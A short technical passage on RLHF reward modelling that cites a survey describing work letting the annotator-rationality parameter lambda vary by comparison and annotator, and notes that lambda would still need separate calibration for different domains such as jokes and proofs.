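*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes 2022 work by Daniels-Koch and Freedman that lets λ vary with both the comparison and the annotator. The developer would still have to calibrate λ separately for jokes and for proofs, using comparisons with known reward differences.
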